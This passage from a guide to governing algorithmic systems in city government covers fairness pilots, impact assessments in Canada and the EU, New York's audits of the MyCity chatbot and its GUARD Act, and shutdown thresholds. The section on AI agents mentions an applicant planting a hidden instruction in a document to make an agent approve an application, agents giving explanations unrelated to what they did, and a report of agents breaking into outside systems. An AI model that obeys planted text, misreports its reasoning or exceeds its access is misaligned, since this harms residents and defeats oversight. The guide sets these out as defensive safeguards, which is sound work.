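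The elected council had abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before that vote, because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly. The City of Amsterdam's decision, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), does not mention Smart Check. It promises a new system and says that in the meantime the city will consult organisations that represent benefit recipients.

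Ending the project left the city relying on caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. The city's tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, the same groups that the model later wrongly flagged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it was also a decision to return to a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on problems such as the cost of living and the amount of paperwork for people on benefits.

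Both are right, because a biased human process is a reason to look for something better but does not show that this model was better. De Zwart suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. A wrongly flagged resident would then get an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

### Choosing a measure and a stopping rule

A city should choose its error measure based on what happens to the people its model flags. If a flag leads to an investigation, the main concern is flagging blameless people. If it leads to a voucher, the worse mistake is missing a family that will lose its home, so the city should compare how many such families the model misses in each group. Child-welfare reviews need both measures, because an unnecessary review can frighten a family and a missed case can leave a child in danger.

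The pilot must also be large enough to detect unfairness. For a standard test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the city needs roughly this many people in each:

7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false positive shares. For the original gap of 13.70 and 17.68 per cent, the formula gives about 1,300 people per group. Amsterdam's whole pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications, so an inconclusive result should have been expected.

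With a stopping rule, a city decides in advance which results will end the pilot. Amsterdam required certainty that there was no unintended discrimination, which no pilot can provide. After the results came in, the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, while the alderman wanted to stop. A more useful rule might be to end the pilot if the model wrongly flags 3 percentage points more of one group than another, or if it flags more people overall than caseworkers do. The rule should also set how many applications the city will test before it decides, and whether it will extend the pilot once or end it if the results are unclear.

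The city should apply the same tests to its caseworkers. Caseworkers and the model could assess the same applications separately, and investigators could then check the flagged cases without knowing whether a caseworker or the model flagged them. The city should also check a random sample of the unflagged applications. In Amsterdam's first trial, these checks had no consequences for applicants, which is a good way to begin.

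The Participation Council's main objection was that the city should not screen every applicant to catch a few, and no stopping rule would have resolved it. Before staff build anything, elected councillors should decide whether such screening is acceptable and what will happen to the existing process if the model fails. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

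## Writing an algorithmic impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured record, made before a city uses a system, of whom the system could affect, how badly, and what the city will do about it. It gives the city a chance to settle the hard questions while it can still cancel the system without losing much money. Amsterdam's councillors learned about Smart Check so late that stopping it meant writing off most of the money.

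### What to settle before launch

Suppose a city wants a model that picks rent-benefit applications for checking. Vague answers in an impact assessment are easy to write and hard to dispute, so the table pairs each one with a more useful answer.

| Question | Vague answer | Useful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is it for? | To improve efficiency | To find more applications with errors while checking fewer people |
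| What law allows it? | It complies with privacy rules | The section that allows checks, and the one that allows each kind of data |
| Who gains and who loses? | All residents benefit | Most applicants face fewer checks, but people with irregular earnings may face more |
| How bad could it get, and can the city undo it? | Some inconvenience | Payments stop for six weeks, and a tenant who misses rent could be evicted |
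| What else could the city do? | Manual checks are too slow | Check at random, simplify the form, or change nothing, with expected results for each |
| What are the safeguards? | A person makes the final decision | Payments continue during a check, and staff see why the model picked the case |
| Who signs? | The project team | The head of benefits, by name, after the council has approved the purpose |

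Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) lists harms and redress as the last of ten components of the assessment process. For the rent-benefit model, redress would mean back-payment and help with arrears for anyone whose payments stopped by mistake. A city that can't explain how it would provide both isn't ready to launch the model.

The person who signs the assessment needs enough authority to stop the project. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, the signer is the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme or another senior official whom the department head names.

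### How Canada scores a system

Canada has one of the most developed algorithmic impact assessments. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must publish the final results before a system goes into production, and update the results when the system's functions or scope change. The directive does not bind cities, but they can reuse the assessment questionnaire under an open licence.

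The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The sample questions below paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The maximum scores are Canada's, but the scores for the rent-benefit model are invented.

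| Area | A typical question | Maximum | Rent-benefit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | Does the programme serve disadvantaged groups? | 22 | 12 |
| System | Is there a manual fallback? | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | Is the algorithm a trade secret? | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | Does it concern social assistance, policing or another listed field? | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Can the department reverse the effects? | 52 | 25 |
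| Data | Does the system use personal information? | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 169 | 82 |

The safeguard questions produce a separate mitigation score of at most 77. If a department gets at least 80 per cent of those points, which means 62 or more, it may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score:

final score = raw score × 0.85

Without the deduction, the final score equals the raw score. Public Services and Procurement Canada received the deduction under an older version of the tool, for a prototype assistant to help staff clear a backlog of pay cases. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show that the deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46, which put the prototype at Level II.

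The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets one of four levels. The directive's main requirements for each level are roughly these:

| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
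| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Level II and above, departments must also tell people that the system is in use and analyse how it affects people of different genders and backgrounds.

### One assumption that changes the level

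The rent-benefit model's 82 points are 49 per cent of the maximum, so it is at Level II. The team reached that score by assuming that payments continue during a check. Suppose they stop instead, and that each step up on a multiple-choice question adds one point. Four answers then change:

- The effects go from "reversible" to "difficult to reverse", which is two steps.
- They last for years instead of a short time, because an eviction can follow someone for years. This adds two more.
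- The effect on people's economic interests goes from moderate to high.
- The effect of wrongly selecting someone also goes from moderate to high.

The total rises by 6 to 88, or 52 per cent, which raises the model to Level III, although the algorithm and its error rate have not changed. A city could honestly get the lower level by continuing to pay people during checks.

But the city could also return to Level II by raising its mitigation score. With 61 points for safeguards, there is no deduction and the model stays at Level III, but with 62 the final score is 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44 per cent. Adding one more logging procedure could therefore remove the requirements for a human decision and for the department head's approval, even though payments would still stop.

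Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted no one could still score 67, or 87 per cent, and receive the full deduction.

The scoring also understates some serious risks. A system with the maximum of 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent, which is Level II. No real system would score like that, but a low total can still hide a severe harm. Teams are also instructed to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which makes a system look safer on the risk questions.

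A city that borrows the tool could correct these problems fairly easily. It could give unknown risks the highest score and make the deduction conditional on consulting the people most affected. It could also put any system that might cause irreversible harm at Level III or above, whatever its total. The total would then help decide how much review a system needs, but good paperwork could not offset a severe harm.

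### Europe's fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions education, social services and housing as examples of such services. According to the law firm Freshfields, public bodies must assess every use on the act's high-risk list except those linked to critical infrastructure. For the kinds of system that cities use, this means roughly the following:

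| Use | Does Article 27 require an assessment? |
| --- | --- |
| Deciding who gets or loses a benefit | Yes |
| Scoring benefit applicants to choose whom to check | Almost certainly |
| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Identifying people in a crowd by their faces | Yes, where the law allows the use at all |
| Ranking buildings for fire inspection | Probably not |
| Predicting which streets will have burglaries | Probably not, if the system does not profile people |
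| Timing traffic signals | No |

The assessment must describe how and how often the city will use the system, which groups it could harm, how staff will oversee it, and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The city must then notify its national regulator of the results. Article 27 doesn't require the city to consider doing without the system or to consult residents.

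This duty was to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start date for uses such as benefits.

The Omnibus also made the assessment easier to complete. Cities may reuse relevant parts of the data-protection assessments they already have to make for many systems, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire. But Freshfields points out that a data-protection assessment has a narrower focus. A city that only copied one could miss an effect on access to justice, such as a benefit decision that nobody can explain to a tribunal.

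Another change should make the assessments more accurate. Cities that use high-risk systems are now allowed, but not required, to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary, other data would not be enough, and they follow strict safeguards. Without such data, a city can name the groups it is worried about but cannot check how the system affects them.

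### The Dutch assessment and San José's pilot

*Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* lists several methods from 2020 and 2021, including the Dutch Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA). Lawyers, data specialists and managers work through its questions together. They discuss why they want the system, what data and algorithm it will use, and how staff will act on its output. Then they ask which rights it affects and how seriously, whether it would achieve its aim, whether a milder method would do, and whether the aim justifies the intrusion.

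For the rent-benefit model, the question about milder methods might lead the team to a form that catches mistakes as people fill it in. This form could prevent some of the errors the model is supposed to find.

IAMA produces a written argument instead of a score. This makes it harder for good record-keeping to offset a severe harm in the assessment, but it also makes systems harder to compare, and a persuasive manager can sway the team. The two approaches work reasonably well together if a city uses IAMA's questions to decide whether to proceed and Canadian-style impact levels to decide how much outside review to require.

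San José, California, tried to involve residents more directly. In July 2023 its council told staff to test whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle. Companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, dumped rubbish and blocked cycle lanes, along with tents and vehicles that people were living in.

The city's privacy office worked with AIMLab, part of the research institute Data & Society, on an assessment that let community organisations respond to the pilot. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents worried the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing, and wanted to know which the city intended.

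The Guardian put the pilot on its front page while the assessment was under way. After a public outcry, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the pilot and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese give the newspaper most of the credit for persuading the city to act, although they work for the institute that ran the assessment and had reason to claim more for it. But the assessment probably influenced what the city did next, because residents had already given the city an alternative. City staff thought that publishing the assessment earlier would have answered some of the newspaper's concerns.

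### Do assessments change anything?

San José changed a system substantially after an assessment, but front-page news coverage also contributed. Canada has probably published dozens of assessments, but they are a poor guide to how many projects an assessment has stopped. Departments publish the final version shortly before production, so a team that gave up at the design stage might never publish anything. If Canada also published the first version of each assessment and a list of abandoned projects, researchers could see what changed between the first and final versions and which projects were dropped.

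The published assessments do not cover all government AI either. According to the OECD, Canada built its federal AI register partly from these assessments, but also from sources such as information requests and answers to questions in parliament.

The quality of algorithmic impact assessments was uneven but improving in 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Published examples show how much depends on the department's own judgement. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model that helps to decide which employment insurance claims officers recalculate first. The model scored 30 and was rated Level I, so the department did not have to seek an outside review or tell claimants. Another assessment covers a tool for reducing a backlog of employment insurance work. The Government of Canada answered "no" when asked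 whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, though a claimant waiting for the money to pay rent might have answered "yes".

A low impact level can also serve as publicity for a system. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* says an assessment found one tool to have "little to no impact on Canadians", which is the official label for Level I. The rating may well be fair, since officers still make every decision to refuse a passport, but readers could easily mistake a department's rating of its own system for an independent finding.

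Research on older kinds of assessment gives little reason to expect better without outside pressure. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, found that officials often start assessments late and do the minimum. It cites studies of regulatory assessments in Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the EU. In the Netherlands, officials tended to fill in the template for new regulations so late that they had little room to consider alternatives.

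### The proposer's timetable and the proposer's answers

The department that wants a system usually assesses it. This makes sense because its staff know the programme best and are the ones who can change the design. But they also want the project to succeed. The World Privacy Forum notes that Canadian departments have no duty to work with the central team responsible for the assessment tool.

The obvious remedy is outside review, which the Government of Canada (2025) requires from Level II upwards. But a department that underestimates the risks can end up at Level I, where nobody outside checks its answers. A city could help catch such mistakes by having an outsider review a random sample of Level I assessments. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* go further and provide for an expert audit, a supervisory authority and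 a way for people to complain. To save money, a small city might share reviewers with its neighbours.

Timing is harder to fix, because even an assessment completed at the start of design comes after someone has decided to design a system. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before production, and must consult their lawyers before they build or buy anything. New York's GUARD Act also provides for assessments before deployment.

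The wording of an impact assessment can make it seem unreasonable to do without an AI system. Canada's form includes a question about whether the department considered alternatives without automation. But for the form's question about what would happen without the system, the possible answers are five ways the service would suffer and "other". A city should add the option "residents would be no worse off", and have the council read a one-page answer to that question before it releases any money.

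Criticism has improved Canada's tool before. The questionnaire now asks departments why they want to automate, and the directive requires them to publish assessments before a system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed both changes.

### Residents and vendors

On Canada's form, a department reports whether it consulted the people most affected and those whom the system would harm, and it can answer no if it explains why. Even a full consultation may have little effect. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop Smart Check, but the city continued.

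An assessment form can't guarantee residents influence, but it can make them harder to ignore. If residents recommend stopping a system, the assessment should include their advice in their own words and a signed reply from the official who decided to continue. Young and Kneese also recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and hold public sessions, while keeping some sessions private for the people most at risk. For example, someone living in a van may not want to say so at a televised hearing.

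Consultation takes time, and Young and Kneese count slower projects as a benefit in themselves. Their view is often right for a camera system but less convincing when the delay leaves people waiting for help, so the assessment should describe what happens to those people in the meantime.

Vendors can also prevent a city from assessing a system by withholding information about it. They have a legitimate interest in keeping their code from competitors, and publishing the exact signs of fraud could help people avoid detection. But neither is a reason to withhold the information from an independent reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

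The city has to secure this access in the contract, because a vendor has little reason to grant it after the sale. Canadian departments can use their compulsory legal consultation to find out whether trade secrets or licences would limit their testing of a system. The Omnibus gives some help to a city that builds its own high-risk system from bought parts, because suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give it. If a vendor refuses any access, the assessment should treat the risks the city cannot examine as high.

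### Recording a conflict between groups

Canada's questionnaire asks about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, and whether some groups will suffer the worst effects. It also asks whether the system performs differently for different groups and whether the difference is justified. But a yes-or-no answer to the last question does not show who gains and who loses as a result, or who decided this was acceptable.

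Suppose 10,000 people apply for the rent benefit each year, and 2,000 of them have irregular earnings. The city compares its current process with the model, and with a version of the model that limits needless checks (those that find no error) to 6 per cent of any group.

| | Current process | Model | Model with limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors found | 400 | 440 | 410 |
| Needless checks, irregular earnings | 120 (6%) | 180 (9%) | 120 (6%) |
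| Needless checks, everyone else | 480 (6%) | 180 (2.25%) | 180 (2.25%) |
| All needless checks | 600 | 360 | 300 |

The city could truthfully report that the model without the limit finds more errors and cuts needless checks by 40 per cent overall. But needless checks on people with irregular earnings would rise by half. The limit prevents this rise, though the city would find 30 fewer errors. The limit doesn't settle the argument, because these applicants would still be nearly three times as likely as everyone else to face a needless check.

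The assessment should therefore keep the groups separate and record what each wanted, what the city chose and who disagreed. An entry might look like this:

> **Needless checks on people with irregular earnings.** Applicants asked the city to use the payslips it already holds before checking anyone. The benefits department preferred the model without a limit because it finds 30 more errors a year. The council voted 9 to 4 for the limit. Two tenants' groups still object to the remaining gap. The department will publish both rates every three months, and the council will reconsider the model if either rate exceeds 6 per cent.

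The assessment entry gives residents who lost out a reason for the decision and a number they can hold the city to. It also prevents the head of benefits from deciding a question of fairness that the council should decide.

Before it runs the test, the city should ask residents and caseworkers which groups to compare. If it had divided applicants only by age and sex, the table might have shown no conflict. Some groups will be too small for reliable percentages. If only 15 applicants use a sign-language interpreter, one needless check would change their rate by almost 7 percentage points, and publishing the figure could identify someone. For groups this small, the city should leave out the percentage and, with the applicants' permission, describe the problem in words.

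## Auditing a running system, hearing complaints and switching it off

An impact assessment records what a city expects a system to do. Once the system is running, someone other than the staff who run it needs to audit what it does. Auditors have examined New York's use of AI several times since 2023. They found many problems, but they mostly looked at rules and contracts. A city also needs to know how often its systems make mistakes and whether they do any good.

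### Three kinds of audit

| | Management audit | Model audit | Outcome audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Are there rules, and do staff follow them? | How often is the system wrong, for which groups, and is it getting worse? | Did residents fare better than they would have without it? |
| Data needed | Policies, contracts, approvals, interviews | Inputs, outputs, correct answers and each person's group | What happened to residents, and to similar people the system did not affect |
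| Who can get them | Comptrollers and inspectors general | The agency and vendor, and outsiders they let in | The agency, often with help from hospitals, courts or schools |
| What it misses | Harm done by a system that follows every rule | Accurate predictions that lead to useless action | Often the reason for a good or bad result |

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 55* (2025) requires regular audits of whether police follow their facial recognition policy. Officers could follow the policy while the software kept suggesting the wrong people, and these audits would not reveal the errors.

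Auditors have to recheck models because of drift, a change in the world that makes an old model less accurate. New York's fire department refits its fire-risk model every month, but it uses five years of incidents. If a new kind of battery started causing fires six months ago, only about a tenth of the data would cover the period since then.

Outcome audits are the most useful kind of audit for residents and probably the rarest. They need a comparison group, such as districts that get the system a year later, which a city usually has to plan before launch.

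### Running outsiders' tests on the city's data

A university or newspaper can test the model without receiving the city's benefit records, which the city can't simply hand over. They write their test as a program and try it on made-up records. The city then runs the program on the real records and returns only totals, such as how many blameless people the model flagged in each group. It should withhold totals for very small groups. Otherwise, someone could ask for the number of errors among 41 people, then among 40 of them, and work out whether the model was wrong about the remaining person.

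The weakness of this arrangement is that the outsiders have to trust the city's choice of records. Suppose a model flagged 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly, but 200 of those 300 are appealing and their cases are in a separate file. If the city runs the test on only the main file, even by honest mistake, the error rate will be 100 out of 800, or 12.5 per cent, instead of 30 per cent.

An auditor with legal access can reduce the risk by picking case files at random and checking that each one is in the data. If a fifth of the cases are missing, a sample of 20 files has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing case. The auditor should also read some of the files, because the city's own staff usually decided which flags counted as wrong.

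### Three recommendations, three years later

New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's AI governance in February 2023. It covered the four agencies responsible for child welfare, schools, police and buildings, and found "significant shortfalls in oversight", according to beSpacific. Agencies had to report some of their AI tools but had no rules on how to use them. For example, the buildings department let private inspectors use AI alongside a hands-on inspection to look for defects in facades without telling it, according to The Forum. If masonry later fell, the department might not know whether the software had missed a crack.

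The auditors made three recommendations: adopt a single framework for AI, find the gaps in existing policies, and fill them. In a follow-up on 27 August 2026, they found that the city had only partly carried out each one. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But agencies could treat the risk assessments as voluntary, and the city still had no complete inventory of its tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

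Smart Cities Dive lists other unfinished work, including requirements for approving tools and procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. This work would let somebody outside an agency reject a tool or notice that one had stopped working, while the work the city had finished mostly gives agencies advice. The audits are good evidence that these controls were missing, but they did not measure how many residents suffered as a result.

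### The MyCity chatbot

New York launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring city services together. In early 2024 journalists found it advising owners to break the law, for example by saying they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city left it running, which Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, improved some of them, and seems to have limited which questions the bot would answer.

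The New York City Comptroller, a separate official from the state comptroller, examined the bot in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors asked the same question twice, reworded others, and read the technology office's weekly reports and users' ratings. When they asked about business rubbish, the bot replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it could when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the results. The auditors warned that these inconsistencies could be worse for people with learning disabilities or limited English, although they did not measure this.

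The technology office replied that the bot was more than 95 per cent accurate and that only about 2.25 per cent of responses drew negative feedback. The disagreement is largely about what to divide by:

| Measure | Technology office | Comptroller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative feedback, July and August 2025 | About 2%, of all questions | 71%, of the 70 people who gave a rating |
| Accuracy, August 2025 | Over 95%, of prompts recorded with a response | 84.8% to 92.7%, of questions asked |

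The comptroller's accuracy figures are more convincing, because a resident who gets no answer has not been helped. Neither side's feedback figure is a good estimate. The bot received more than 2,200 questions, and fifty people gave a thumbs down. People who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, but those who say nothing are not necessarily satisfied. Somebody who knows the rules should have graded a random sample of answers by how much harm they could do, because wrong advice about tips can make workers lose wages, whereas failing to name the mayor, as this bot did, is embarrassing.

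Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. The city had taken it down by 4 February, five weeks after the audit and about two years after the journalists' tests. StateScoop reported that the foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. The audit may have contributed to the shutdown, but the change of mayor probably mattered more. Officials had told the auditors they had no plans to move the bot out of beta testing, so there was no date by which it had to pass or close.

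### The GUARD Act and its missing office

In November 2025 the city council voted 48–0 to create an oversight office as part of a package called the GUARD Act. The three laws in it require:

- **An Office of Algorithmic Accountability.** It must assess tools before agencies use them, take complaints and comments from the public, and correct problems.
- **Minimum standards for agencies.** New York City Council says these will cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
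- **A public list** of the AI systems that the office has assessed before launch.

The laws leave many decisions to the office. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reports that Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the council that the bills did not specify standards for use or criteria for audits. The list could also omit systems already running, such as the traffic signals in midtown. An early version of the bill requiring the list, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024), would have listed every approved tool, who approved it and when the city stopped using it.

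New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018. Two of its members, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), told the council that the city had withheld information about real systems from them, citing privacy and security. The city then created a post for an algorithms officer and abolished it in 2022.

The new office was due by June 2026. The budget included $1.4 million for six staff, but in July there was no sign that the office existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). City Hall later said it was moving ahead but announced no work or plans, so the office does not appear to be operating yet. When it opens, six people will have to oversee 86 reported tools, about 14 each, as well as handle new tools and complaints.

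On 5 October 2026 the whole council held a hearing on the risks of AI. It lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers (BetaNYC, *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, 2026). The council had called Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, along with whistleblowers, after AI agents broke into outside systems, including those of several federal agencies. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the witnesses. The hearing also covered a series of bills on AI safeguards (EPIC, 2026).

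In November the council passed a ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set prices, over objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). It is unclear how much the hearing contributed to the vote. The ban could protect shoppers, but it does not help families flagged by a city agency, who still need an office to receive their complaints.

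### Public registers

Residents can learn from a register which systems a city uses without waiting for an audit. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020 with a handful of systems each. The UK made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted just 33 records in January 2025. Local councils do not have to take part. New York's list has a stronger legal basis and covers more tools, but agencies decide which tools qualify and may withhold details that could endanger the public or interfere with an investigation.

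An auditor can estimate how much a register leaves out by comparing it with another source, such as payments to vendors. Suppose the register has 60 tools, the payment records reveal 40, and 30 are on both lists. The payment records suggest that the register catches three-quarters of tools (30 ÷ 40), so the total is probably about:

60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80

The two lists together contain 70 tools, so about 10 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because expensive systems are likely to be on both lists and free trials are likely to be on neither.

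The accuracy of register entries is harder to judge because the agencies that use the tools write them. An entry would be more useful if it gave the date of the last audit, the error rates for each group and the number of complaints upheld. There is little evidence that many residents read registers, even though Helsinki and Amsterdam invited them to send feedback. The most likely readers are journalists, researchers and lawyers, who can get a lot of use from a good entry. Residents are more likely to read an entry if the letter about their own case links to it.

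### A complaint that can change the result

Suppose a model picks someone's rent-benefit application for checking, and the city then stops her payments. A working complaint route would have four steps:

1. **Notice.** The letter tells her that software picked her application and how to object.
2. **Reasons.** It gives the facts that mattered in her case, such as a payslip €400 higher than the income she declared. "Your risk score was high" gives her nothing to dispute.
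3. **Human review.** Someone who did not make the decision looks at the original documents and can restore her payments the same day.
4. **Repair.** If the software misread her payslip because it covered five weeks, staff look for everyone else with five-week payslips.

A complaint process starts with notice because people can't complain about something they don't know happened. When New York's child-welfare model flags a family, for example, the family cannot challenge the flag.

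The city should also count complaints to find patterns. If a district normally has two upheld complaints a month, it will have seven or more by chance about once in 220 months. A city with 20 districts checks 240 monthly counts a year, so it should expect roughly one false alarm a year. Seven upheld complaints in a month are therefore a good reason to examine the files, but not enough on their own to switch the system off.

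A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, as New York's law on hiring software shows. The law requires employers that use such software to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. But state auditors later called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had received two complaints, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations (Hoodline, *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog*, 2026). A city should therefore check random cases as well as those people complain about.

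### When an agent acts for the city

When a chatbot gives bad advice about a licence, the licence holder can still decide whether to follow it. An agent could cancel that licence and hundreds of others before anyone noticed. Audits, a complaints process and a way to switch the system off therefore matter more for agents.

Auditors first need a log of every document the agent opened, every change it made, the model version and the employee responsible. The software running the agent should record these automatically. The agent's own explanation is not enough, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did.

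Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do. An agent that checks licence documents needs to read them and draft a recommendation, but it does not need access to housing records or the ability to send emails. The city should enforce these limits through the agent's account instead of relying on instructions. The agent can fail to follow instructions, and an applicant could hide a sentence in a document telling the agent to approve the application.

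The city also needs time to reverse mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 600 licence changes a day and gets 1 per cent wrong, while staff check 30 changes at random. Staff have a 26 per cent chance of finding a mistake each day. On average they will take about four days to find one, and by then the agent will have made about 23. If changes took effect only after five days, staff would have a 78 per cent chance of discovering the problem before it affected anybody. Delaying every change would waste much of the time the agent saves, so the city could let approvals through at once and delay only refusals and cancellations. Some actions, such as sending private data to the wrong person, cannot be reversed, so an employee should have to approve them first.

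The MyCity audit also suggests how to test an agent. The city should give it the same request many times, in good and poor English, and compare what it does. The city should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The thresholds below are examples. A council should set its own before launch, when nobody yet has a bad result to explain away.

| System | Pause the same day if | Switch off unless the council votes to keep it if |
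| --- | --- | --- |
| Business chatbot | An answer tells someone to break the law | It gets at least 17 of 200 test questions wrong, two months running |
| Benefit-check model | Payments stop without an employee's approval | Reviewers overturn more than 20% of contested decisions in three months |
| Traffic signals | A walk signal fails to appear for three minutes | Pedestrians wait over 10% longer than before, after six months |
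| Licence agent | It gets into a record outside its permissions | Staff have to correct more than 2% of its changes in three months |

A threshold has to allow for chance. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time would fail the monthly test in the table about 2 per cent of the time, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time would almost always fail. Requiring two failures in a row makes the city very unlikely to switch off a good chatbot, but it keeps a bad one running for another month. That delay is acceptable for a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection, but not for a system that can stop someone's rent money.

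The project team should be able to pause a system but not to restart it alone. Staff also need a way to do the work while it is off, and should practise it. This fallback may have faults too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did, so the city should also measure those. For a system that sorts emergency calls, going back to the previous version may be safer than switching it off.

None of this works if the contract gets in the way. A city should insist on terms such as these:

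- **Exit:** it can leave without a penalty if the system crosses a published threshold.
- **A switch:** its own staff can turn the system off, so that they need not resort to rubbish bags as Dayton did.
- **Data:** the city owns the data and can export it in a common format, and the vendor deletes its copies.
- **Updates:** the vendor gives notice before changing the model and keeps the old version available.
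- **Access:** auditors can see the logs and run their own tests.
- **Payment in stages:** the vendor gets paid as it delivers.

MyCity shows why the last term matters. The technology office paid one contractor $2.5 million but could not show the city comptroller's auditors the roadmap, detailed project plans or cost estimates that the contracts required. The office replied that it had never expected a final plan. Vendors may charge more for strict terms. A small city may have little power to demand such terms alone, but several cities could demand them together by buying as a group.
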